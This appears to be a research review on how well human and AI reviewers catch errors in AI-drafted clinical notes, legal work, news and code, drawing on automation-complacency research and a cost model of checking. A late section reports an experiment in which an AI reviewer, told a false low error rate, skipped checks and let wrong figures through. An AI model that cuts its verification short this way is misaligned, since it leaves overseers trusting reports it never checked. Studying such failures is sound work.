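### Notes, legal memos and news

Reviewers catch errors much better in some drafts than in others. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition tends to get words wrong, which often leaves text that makes no sense, and a clinician who took part in the conversation may remember what was said. AI systems that compose a note from a conversation produce smoother text but can leave things out, and *For the record* finds that these omissions may be especially hard to identify.

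AI systems also have trouble noticing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. All seven errors that no system found were places where Litvak had deleted information. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired or feel rushed, so fatigue can't be the only reason that reviewers overlook missing content.

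Automated counts of the errors that reviewers miss in a working hospital are rough at best. Outside experiments with planted errors, someone has to decide what counts as an error, and those decisions can vary widely. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to search for errors in notes from three AI scribes, which draft a clinical note by listening to the consultation. Changing only the instructions to the reviewing model moved the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI checker with a physician on 100 drafts from Stanford's hospital system. Even when given similar past messages and clinicians' replies, the checker identified only 59 of the physician's 102 error labels and added 75 that the physician had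 not.

Surveys have a different weakness, which is that respondents can report only the errors they found. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of British general practitioners who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of it. These doctors may be as attentive as they sound, but Biro's physicians would probably have described themselves in much the same way.

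LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 127 law students completed legal tasks. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources before it answers, had about the same rate of hallucinations in their work as students who used no AI. In legal research, hallucinations include wrong descriptions of real cases as well as cases that don't exist. The rate in the finished work doesn't show whether the students caught the tool's errors or the tool made few.

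Another trial, summarized in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, bears on whether delegating a draft leaves people less able to judge it. About 100 law students at the University of Minnesota wrote a memo on an unfamiliar legal rule, some with AI and some without. Those who had used AI did no worse on a closed-book test of the principles and did better on a second memo that everyone wrote without AI, although they could consult their first memos, which AI had improved. This is evidence against the idea that people understand less when AI helps them write, at least in the short term. In the last task, however, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with AI, and many of the memos became slightly worse.

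*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) is a case study of journalists who used AI to help script short news videos. Their editor attributed 11 of 15 major errors and 15 of 19 minor ones to the AI. The journalists had accepted these errors and filmed videos containing them. The study doesn't count the AI errors that the journalists removed, so it doesn't show what share they caught.

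Human review failed in a similar way at McClatchy, an American newspaper company. An executive told Columbia Journalism Review that journalists had reviewed an AI-generated article and confirmed it was factual before publishing it. An editor later thought it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement, and the newspaper removed the line. Columbia Journalism Review points out that writers now have to check AI copy against their own reporting for inaccuracies they would never have introduced.

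The table lists the main results, including those from studies that have a useful comparison group but no detection rate.

| Task | Reviewers | Error type | Detection rate | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients (Biro and colleagues) | 20 primary care physicians | Drug-name typo, outdated vaccine guidance, two missed emergencies | 25–35% for each draft | None reported |
| Audio description, better draft (Do and colleagues) | 8 novices | Missing on-screen instruction | 63% (5 of 8) | 88% (14 of 16) of people writing from scratch included it |
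| Audio description, poorer draft | 6 novices | The same missing instruction | 17% (1 of 6) | The same 16 people |
| Audio description, origami | 13 novices | Wrong angle | 8% (1 of 13) | None |
| Audio description, neuroscience | 15 novices | Misplaced circle | 13% (2 of 15), counting any revision | None |
| Speech-recognition notes (*For the record*) | Human reviewers | Clinically significant errors | Not given; errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% | Notes before review |
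| Answers about cataract surgery (Sharma and colleagues) | 9 eye surgeons | Harmful content, not planted | Not measured | 14 harmful ratings when written from scratch, 7 when edited |
| Replies to cancer patients (Chen and colleagues, Boston) | 6 radiation oncologists | Unsafe advice, not planted | Not measured | The same oncologists' own replies |
| Legal tasks (LLRX) | Law students using Vincent AI | Hallucinations, not planted | Not measured | Students without AI, who had a similar rate |

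## Automation complacency, and how reviewing a draft differs from monitoring a machine

Pilots, air traffic controllers and power plant operators spend much of their day monitoring automated systems so that they can notice and handle failures. Psychologists call it automation complacency when someone checks a system less often than some standard requires, and so misses its failures or notices them late. Complacency may explain why the physicians sent patients faulty drafts, but the concept comes from experiments with gauges and radar screens, and someone reading a letter may make mistakes for different reasons from someone watching a gauge.

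### Watching gauges while flying

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. In two experiments, 40 people worked at a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the main version, they kept a drifting target centered by hand, managed the fuel in several tanks, and watched a set of engine gauges, all at the same time. An automated routine normally detected and corrected any malfunction on the gauges. The person had to step in, within about ten seconds, only when the routine failed.

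For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions) or low (9 of every 16). For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. People with constant reliability detected 33% of the routine's failures, while people with changing reliability detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected nearly every failure, however reliable the automated routine was. Evidently they could see the failures and knew how to respond. They missed failures when they had other work and the routine had behaved consistently for a while, even if it had consistently missed almost half of the malfunctions.

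The better routine still failed about twice every ten minutes, far more often than real equipment does. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman ran a more realistic test, with only one automation failure per session. That is closer to a physician's inbox, where seriously wrong drafts may turn up days apart. People were more likely to miss the failure if they also had to do the other two tasks, or if it came late in the session rather than early.

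### Following bad advice

Automation bias is a related failing. A person shows it by following an automated aid's wrong advice, which researchers call a commission error, or by failing to act because the aid gave no warning, which they call an omission error. (An omission error is a lapse by the person, whereas missing content is a gap in the draft.)

In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had people fly a simulated flight with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer sometimes failed to report an event that the instruments showed. People without the computer responded to 97% of these events and people with it responded to 59%, so the computer caused people to miss events. Many people also followed recommendations from the computer that contradicted fully reliable instruments.

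A bad AI draft can cause both errors at once. The reply about stomach viruses gave the wrong advice for a child who probably had ketoacidosis, and its unworried tone did not alert the physician that the case was urgent.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias also affects experts, and working in a team doesn't prevent it.

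In their model, a person's beliefs about the automation and the amount of other work she has affect how much attention she gives it. If she skips a check and nothing bad happens, she learns to check less. When the automation eventually fails, she may not look at the instrument that would reveal the failure, or she may look at it without taking in what it shows. Manzey and colleagues recorded the second problem in experiments where some people accepted a wrong diagnosis after opening every reading that contradicted it. A log showing that a physician opened the patient's record therefore doesn't prove that she compared the dose with the one in it.

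### Long watches and rare errors

People also miss signals when they have nothing else to do. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. Within half an hour, they detected noticeably fewer. This decline over a long watch is called the vigilance decrement. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans.

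In 1993, by contrast, people who had only the gauges to watch detected nearly every failure. The likely reason for the difference is that a double step is brief and easy to mistake for a single one, while a gauge that leaves its normal range stays there for several seconds and looks plainly wrong. People can apparently keep a good watch for half an hour if the failures are obvious enough.

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even at the start of a session. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

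A reviewer may miss more errors because she has become more reluctant to object, even if she can still recognize errors as well as before. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, how well someone can tell faulty items from sound ones, from the criterion, how much evidence she wants before she objects. Suppose a reviewer objects to 80% of faulty drafts (hits) and 20% of sound ones (false alarms). If she becomes more reluctant to object, those figures might fall to 52% and 5%. Her sensitivity is z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, and it is about 1.7 in both cases.

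Her reluctance might even be reasonable. If 10 drafts in 1,000 are faulty, the first criterion would catch eight of them and raise 198 false alarms, while the second would catch five and raise only about 50. Researchers can therefore infer little about a reviewer's ability from her detection rate unless they also count how often she objects to sound drafts.

Complacency can look much like fatigue from outside. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people detect fewer signals when the signals are rare and the watch is long, and that operators check a system less as its failure rate drops. But a complacent operator is attending to something else, while a tired one may be looking straight at the gauge. An operator who expects no failure may be neither tired nor busy, and assumes a doubtful reading is normal.

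### A cause or a label?

An investigator might conclude that a pilot missed a failure because he was complacent, when her only evidence of complacency is that he missed the failure. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use complacency as their main example of this kind of explanation. They object that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into things researchers can measure. They also argue that no observation could prove it false and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. They prefer studying what people do to inferring uncertain states of mind.

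In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to this line of criticism by defending mental workload, trust and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), which critics had also called folk concepts. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behavior, physiology and people's own ratings. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* proposes a compromise, in which such concepts depend largely on how researchers choose to measure them. On this view, a measure of complacency can be useful even if complacency is not a distinct thing in the operator's head.

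Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who divides her attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show that she was complacent, researchers have to establish how often she should have checked and show that she checked less often.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best way is the same however reliable the automation is. In earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient. This is a good argument against growing complacency as the explanation for their poor detection,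 although it depends on the costs in the model and doesn't show that they were monitoring well.

Eye movements provide more direct evidence that people look less. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tracked the eyes of air traffic controllers whose automated aid failed to report two aircraft on a collision course. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less than those who detected it.

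Checking an AI's work less closely can be a sensible choice and still lead to worse decisions. In "Falling Asleep at the Wheel", a field experiment described by the HBS AI Institute, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI assistance of varying quality. He reasoned that people have less incentive to make an effort as AI improves. Recruiters with better AI did put in less effort, and they judged job applications less accurately than recruiters with worse AI.

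Complacency is a fair description when someone's checking falls measurably short of a stated standard, but it explains very little when the only evidence is a missed error, as with Biro's physicians.

### When the machine does more of the work

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. The more of a job automation does, the more it helps when it works and the worse people cope when it fails, especially the first time. Automation can do as little as show a person information, such as the positions of nearby aircraft, or as much as decide what to do and do it.

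One of his examples is a simulated robotic arm, which people steered past obstacles by hand, with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked faultlessly during practice and the first six trials. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, the guidance line led into a table, and the proximity warning failed too. The autopilot had given the best results on routine trials, but people using it coped worst with the failure. People who had only the guidance line did better than manual operators on routine trials and lost little when it failed.

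Wickens gives several reasons why people cope badly when automation goes wrong. They may not notice a problem because they have stopped looking. They may notice it but not understand it, partly because people remember what they have done themselves better than what a machine did for them (the generation effect). Their own skills may also fade over time. He cites a meta-analysis in which people lost situation awareness as automation took over more, but the effect was weak and the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

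An AI that writes a complete reply is like the autopilot, while one that lists the questions a patient has asked is closer to the guidance line. The generation effect is also related to Flower and Hayes's argument. Someone who writes a briefing remembers why she distrusts the 12% figure because she had to look up when the trial began.

### Tests with generative AI

Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, ran six experiments with 1,370 participants on AI complacency, which they define as a tendency to intentionally neglect checking AI output even when it contains errors. They conclude that people do this mainly because nobody holds them accountable for monitoring the output. Complex tasks and heavy workloads strengthened the effect of low accountability, which fits the attentional account. But unlike Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, theirs requires a deliberate choice, so it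 doesn't cover people who check conscientiously and still miss an error.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment. It used computer code instead of prose, so the researchers could establish exactly what was wrong and record how people looked for it. Each of 36 people with some knowledge of Python completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic test fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the test didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions.

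Participants easily identified the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Failure to check wasn't the main problem, since in 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory test, such as running the code or questioning the agent. The table shows where the 43 unfixed cases went wrong.

| Where the review failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic test alone | 6 |
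| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect and didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

One task was to write code that totals a customer's charges, and the defect was that the code ignored refunds. Asking the agent to "check" the code might not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge, though sensible, would not. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to turn the written requirements into a specific question about refunds.

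Participants felt sure of their work whether or not they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. They also spent longer on the tasks they got right, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, and spent more of that time not typing. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that participants who failed would have succeeded with five more minutes.

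Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It resembles the loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which each uneventful success leads people to check a little less.

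### Gauges and drafts compared

Researchers can't assume that people reviewing AI-drafted emails will catch errors at the same rate as pilots monitoring cockpit automation, because some differences between the tasks should raise the rate and others should lower it.

| Feature | Monitoring a machine | Reviewing a draft | Likely effect on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | The machine sets it | The reviewer sets it | Better |
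| Competing work | Often simultaneous | Often waiting in a queue | Better, unless people interrupt her |
| Permanence of the evidence | A reading may last seconds | The text stays on the page | Better |
| Clarity of failure | A value outside its range | A fluent sentence that may be false | Worse |
| Feedback | Often quick | Late or absent | Worse |
| Standard | Usually fixed in advance | Different for each text | Worse |
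| Power to act | Intervene or take over | Change any part, or start again | Better, if she uses it |

A physician reviewing a draft can set her own pace and reread the text, but she may not use these advantages. People watching the gauges had only ten seconds to respond, while she can read a sentence five times and look up the dose before she sends anything. She can also approve the draft in ten seconds, and with forty messages waiting, she may work little slower than the simulator's pace.

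Complacency appears when people have competing work, so a reviewer in a quiet office should do better than someone flying a simulator. Messages that can wait take up less attention than a drifting target that needs steering immediately. But in a clinic, phones and colleagues also compete for the physician's attention. The review itself involves several tasks, so while she is softening an abrupt sentence, she isn't considering whether the patient needs a blood test.

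In the gauge task, everyone knew what a failure looked like. Text can contain equally clear failures, such as a reply addressed to the wrong patient, but the serious errors in AI drafts tend to resemble correct sentences. The visible and silent defects in the coding experiment differed in the same way. Missing content is an extreme case, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

Feedback matters because people adjust their checking to what happens when they skip it. A pilot who overlooks a wrong setting will often find out from the aircraft's behavior, but a physician who overlooks a bad reply may never find out, especially if the patient goes to another hospital. The physician will then count the reply as a success. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% in the second round, when they checked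 about as often but aimed their checks better. Practice could account for some of that improvement.

The reviewer's greatest disadvantage is probably the lack of a ready standard. A gauge's correct range stays the same from day to day, but a good reply to a patient depends on that patient's symptoms and what the physician intends to do about them. Monitoring tasks can have the same problem. Wickens describes an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended maneuvers, such as a climb, to keep aircraft apart. They all had a radar view from above, which couldn't show whether a climb would lead to another conflict, and half also had a side view showing altitude. After a long run of good advice, the aid recommended a maneuver that sent an aircraft towards a third one. The participants with the side view coped much better with this first failure.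 The side view gave them something to compare the advice with, though it may also have drawn more of their attention to the problem.

A reviewer can also rewrite the draft, whereas a machine's operator may be able to take over but can rarely redo what the machine has already done. A physician who discards the draft and writes her own reply can remove even faults she never noticed, as the experts who revised the coach's letter did. But rewriting takes most of the time that the draft was supposed to save.

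### Misses without distraction

In the 1993 experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure. If people who have only a draft to check still miss many errors, divided attention can't fully explain the misses. The obvious other explanation is that they have only a weak standard to compare the draft against.

Reviewers miss errors even when nothing distracts them. The programmers worked on one task at a time and moved on when they were satisfied, but left 43 of 71 silent defects in the code. Of the 13 novices who edited audio descriptions, 12 left in the wrong angle, though they had only a video and a draft to attend to. Biro's physicians may be another example, if they had no other work.

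But the gauge failures were also unusually easy to see, so good detection there doesn't imply good detection of subtler errors. In Daneman and Stainton's experiment, proofreaders had only one task, knew how to spell and knew the essays contained errors, but they still missed some. Neither distraction nor ignorance of the standard explains that very well, so some errors are hard to see even when a reader is looking for them.

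A reviewer's attention can also fail without a second task. Her mind may wander, or she may decide that the task doesn't deserve much effort. One programmer reported putting in less work because the tasks "felt low stakes". Reviewers may also knowingly leave in text they disagree with, as an eye surgeon did with advice about hair washing, so an uncorrected problem doesn't always mean that the reviewer missed it.

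The idea of a weak standard also needs to be more precise. The programmers could reopen the full list of requirements at any time, the novices could replay the video, and the physicians had been to medical school, so all of them had access to what they needed, at least in principle. But many of them seem to have lacked a specific question at the right moment, such as whether a refund cancels a charge or whether this child could have diabetes. Flower and Hayes would have called such a question a middle-range goal.

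The coding experiment best supports this reading because it recorded participants' checks as well as the result. In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested a specific requirement. Only five participants produced the result that revealed the problem and then misread it. The experiment is still only indirect evidence about reviewing text, and lack of effort or skill could explain why some participants asked no specific question. But it suggests that removing distractions alone is unlikely to bring reviewers anywhere near the detection rates reported in 1993.

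An experiment could separate these causes by giving reviewers the same drafts with planted errors and changing one condition at a time, since each cause should produce a different result.

| Possible cause of misses | Change that should raise detection most | What reviewers should do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Divided attention | Remove the other work | Find the error when they reread the draft undisturbed |
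| No specific standard in mind | State what a correct reply must contain | Miss it again on rereading, but see it once they know the standard |
| Rarity of errors | Put errors in more of the drafts | Object to more sound drafts as well |
| Vigilance decrement | Move the error to the start of the session | Find it after a rest |
| Tolerance | Ask for every fault, however small | Say that they noticed the error and left it |

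The most important version would combine the first two changes. One group would review drafts with nothing else to do, and another would review them while answering calls. Half of each group would first see a short list of what the reply must establish, such as whether the patient has chest pain. If divided attention is the main cause, most of the missed errors should occur during calls, and the list should help little without them. If the main cause is the standard reviewers judge the draft against, those without calls should still miss errors until they get the list. Both causes could contribute, and then the list might help less during calls because reviewers have no attention left to use it.

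A list item such as "check for chest pain" gives reviewers a standard to compare the draft with, but it also tells them where to look. To separate these effects, the researchers would need a group that is told only where to look, perhaps by an instruction to read the second paragraph with particular care. If these reviewers look closely at the right paragraph and still approve it, they were paying attention but had nothing to compare it with. Another group should write its own replies without a draft, because if physicians would never have thought to ask about chest pain, delegating the writing can't be why they missed it.

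## How much checking is worth the time

A physician could catch more errors by spending twenty minutes on every drafted reply, but then she might as well write the replies herself. Light review is sensible when drafts are rarely wrong, errors take a long time to find, or errors do little harm. It is a mistake when the reviewer has misjudged one of these conditions. Lijo (2026) expresses the trade-off as a formula in *Counting the Bandages*, building on the theory of search in B. O. Koopman's 1946 report for the US Navy.

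### The checking formula

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Lijo's example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Probability that a draft contains an error | Varies |
| κ (kappa) | Average minutes of checking needed to find an error that is there | 5 |
| R | Minutes needed to repair an error once found | 10 |
| c | Minutes that an escaped error costs someone later | 600 |
| V | Minutes the reviewer spends checking | Her choice |

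Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that the reviewer searches steadily, so each minute gives her the same chance of finding an error she hasn't found yet. If there is an error, her chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time in minutes she needs to find it. With κ = 5, she has a 63% chance of finding the error within five minutes and an 86% chance within ten.

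Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute later. After V minutes, the probability that the draft contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is q × exp(−V/κ). If there is one, she has roughly a 1/κ chance of finding it in the next minute. Finding it saves c − R minutes, because repairing the error takes R minutes and dealing with its consequences would take c. The next minute of checking therefore saves, on average, q × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ minutes.

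V is zero at the start, so the first minute of checking saves more time than it takes only if q is above κ/(c − R). Lijo writes this threshold as q†. In the example it is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If less than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, checking takes more time than it saves.

Above the threshold, the reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save exactly one minute. That happens when exp(−V/κ) = q†/q, which gives V = κ ln(q/q†), where ln is the natural logarithm. If 10% of drafts contain an error, q is 11.8 times the threshold and the best checking time is about 12.3 minutes. She then catches 91.5% of the errors, and about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error.

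### Trusting the AI too much

Now suppose that 10% of drafts still contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 1% do. The same formula gives her a checking time of about 50 seconds. She catches 15% of the errors, and about 8.5% of drafts go out with an error, ten times as many as before.

She will look efficient because she spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but the extra errors she misses take up so much time later that the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still does some checking, loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes. Overestimating it tenfold wastes only 7 minutes, so it is safer to trust the AI too little than too much.

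This reviewer chose the right amount of checking for the error rate she believed in, and she wasn't being lazy or distracted. Biro's physicians may have done something similar. Four of their 18 drafts (22%) contained a serious error, and at that rate the right amount of checking in Lijo's example would be 16 minutes, with a detection rate of 96%. The physicians' actual detection rates were 25–35%, which is what the formula gives for someone who believes that about 1.2% of drafts are faulty. The costs in the example are invented, so this doesn't show what the physicians believed, but it does show that a habit suited to a reliable system can look very poor in an experiment with many planted errors.

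### Why a better AI model may not mean fewer errors

The table shows the formula's results for AI models of different quality. The other values stay the same, and the reviewer is assumed to know the true error rate.

| Drafts containing an error | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts sent with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
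| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column doesn't change until the error rate falls below the threshold, because the reviewer checks until the remaining risk is 0.85%. She reaches that point sooner with a better AI model, and each tenfold drop in the error rate saves 2.3κ minutes, or 11.5 minutes here. A hospital that buys a better model to protect patients may therefore save physicians time without reducing the risk to patients.

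The detection rate also falls as the AI improves, even when the reviewer does everything right. A rate of 15% would be worrying if one draft in ten were faulty, but it is reasonable when only one in a hundred is. Researchers who study how operators should divide their attention make a similar point about missed alarms.

Faster checking does reduce the number of errors that get past review. If placing the sources beside the draft cut κ from five minutes to one, the threshold would fall to 0.17%. With 10% of drafts faulty, the reviewer would spend about four minutes instead of 12 and let through a fifth as many errors.

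### When checking can stop

A reviewer can stop checking once she has established that the error rate is below q†. Suppose she audits k drafts thoroughly and finds no errors. If the true rate were q†, the probability of this result would be (1 − q†)^k. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than q†, she needs this probability to be 5% or less, so k must be at least ln 20 divided by −ln(1 − q†). Since ln 20 is about 3 and −ln(1 − q†) is close to q† when q† is small, she needs about 3/q† clean drafts. In the example, the exact number is 352.

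Auditing 352 drafts at 20 minutes each would take her 117 hours. The run must contain no errors, and even an AI model that errs in only one draft in a thousand has a 30% chance of making at least one error in that many drafts. The result applies only to the kind of task she audited. If her audits find only half of the errors, she needs about twice as many audits.

She needs more clean drafts before giving up review when errors do more harm. If a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the threshold drops to 0.083% and she needs about 3,600 clean drafts. Giving up review is therefore easiest to justify where errors matter least.

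### Several errors, and uneven searching

The reply about lisinopril had five faults, so the assumption of one error per draft is unrealistic. This matters little if the reviewer can find each error independently and keeps looking after the first, because she can then replace q with the average number of errors per draft and keep the same formula. But under Flower and Hayes's precedence rule, a reviser who finds a problem with the whole text stops looking for smaller ones. If she then patches the draft instead of rewriting it, the smaller errors remain.

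People don't search steadily either. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that rare targets make people give up sooner in visual search. Under the formula, stopping sooner is correct up to a point. But *No stone unturned* cites evidence that people also examine each object faster when targets are rare. A reviewer may then find fewer errors per minute than before, and won't notice if they use only time to decide when to stop. When Lijo tried other patterns of search, the logarithmic rule failed and the share of escaped errors changed with the quality of the AI. Over-trust still made the work faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, and made no difference in the other.

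A single value of q also doesn't reflect differences between drafts, and a reviewer would do better if she knew which ones to suspect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of showing people how uncertain an AI's answer was. When people saw the uncertainty of the whole answer, 51% reported searching the internet when the AI was wrong and 40% when it was right. When they were shown no uncertainty, they checked wrong answers no more than right ones.

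### Who pays for an escaped error

The time lost to an error that escapes review is hard to know, and experience can mislead. If 99% of escaped errors take up ten minutes each and 1% take up 60,000, the average is about 610 minutes, but a reviewer who has seen only the common kind will think it is ten. If fixing an error during review also takes ten minutes, she will conclude that checking is never worthwhile.

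The physician may also not bear the loss herself. If a missed error loses the hospital and the patient 600 minutes but loses her only 60, her own threshold is 5/50, or 10%. If 10% of drafts are faulty, her best choice is not to check at all, but the hospital would want her to check for 12 minutes.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result, weighing her own gains and losses instead of her employer's. In the model, a tiny difference in how well two workers can verify AI output can lead one to check it and the other to accept it unchecked. Workers who are poor at verifying may become less valuable to their employer than they were without AI, even though they know how good the AI is and act rationally. This result is theoretical, but it describes a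 failure of review that better information about error rates wouldn't fix.

Paying people for accurate work gets more expensive as AI improves, because a reviewer's effort changes the outcome only when the AI has made an error. If errors become 100 times rarer, a bonus for correct results has to be roughly 100 times larger to make the same effort worthwhile. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this "human-AI contracting paradox". *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version, in which the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit if pay depends only on observed accuracy.

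### Errors that checking can't find

The most serious gap in the formula is that it doesn't account for errors the reviewer wouldn't find however long she looked. She can reread a reply for an hour and still not think to ask about chest pain, or not learn that the patient's record contains an old dose.

Let a be the share of errors that she can find by checking. The value of each minute of checking is then multiplied by a, so the best checking time becomes κ ln(aq/q†), provided aq is above the threshold q†. The share of drafts that go out with an error becomes (1 − a)q + q†. If she can find 70% of errors and 10% of drafts are faulty, she should check for 10.6 minutes, and 3.85% of drafts will still go out with an error. More than three quarters of those errors are ones she could not find however long she checked.

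A better AI model does reduce escaped errors in this case. If the error rate falls from 10% to 2% and checking can still find the same share of errors, escaped errors fall from 3.85% to 1.45%. So the claim that better models save time without improving quality holds only for errors that checking can reveal. Clean audits have the same limit, because an auditor who can't recognize an error will count the draft as clean.

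### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the theory on an AI reviewer checking drafts by another AI. The results aren't direct evidence about people, but they show what happens when a reviewer is told how much time each check takes and each missed error wastes. Each draft gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up lines in the companies' financial statements. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

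When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it checked either every figure or none. It made no lookups in three out of four reviews when the error rate was 2%, and checked every figure in all reviews when the rate was 10% or higher. A single lookup caught about a third of the errors, but the reviewer rarely checked only some of the figures.

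The escape rate stays constant only if the reviewer cuts back on checking gradually. With the experiment's costs, a reviewer who checks all or nothing should check everything when 5% of drafts are faulty and nothing when 4% are. Improving the AI so that 4% of drafts are faulty instead of 5% would then raise the escape rate from zero to 4%.

Lijo also told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were faulty when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer then looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, though it had looked something up in all 40 when it knew the true rate. A wrong figure survived in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. By the stated time values, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft but caused a later loss of 135 minutes. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure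 unverified and then checked nothing.

The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed. People are less dependable. The programmers, for example, misread a revealing result that they had produced. The reviewer could also check everything in nine lookups, whereas a physician can't look up every question that a reply fails to ask.

### Do people respond to costs and stakes?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that people check an AI's answers more when checking is easier or earns them more. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. They accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, and when the AI's explanation was easier to check. In one small group, the display highlighted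 where the AI's route went through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

A reward may also help with rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that it reduces people's tendency to miss rare targets.

But a bonus had no clear effect in *Bias in the Loop*, a much larger experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025). They asked 2,784 people to check ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half could earn an extra £0.75 if they were among the most accurate tenth. Reviewers may have thought that too small or too unlikely to bother with. They may also have been trying hard already and lacked the knowledge to do better. They caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that they could recognize only by understanding the rules for which figures counted. Extra time won't help reviewers find errors of the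 second kind if they don't understand those rules. Time spent was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, although a fuller analysis found that slower reviewers missed somewhat fewer errors.

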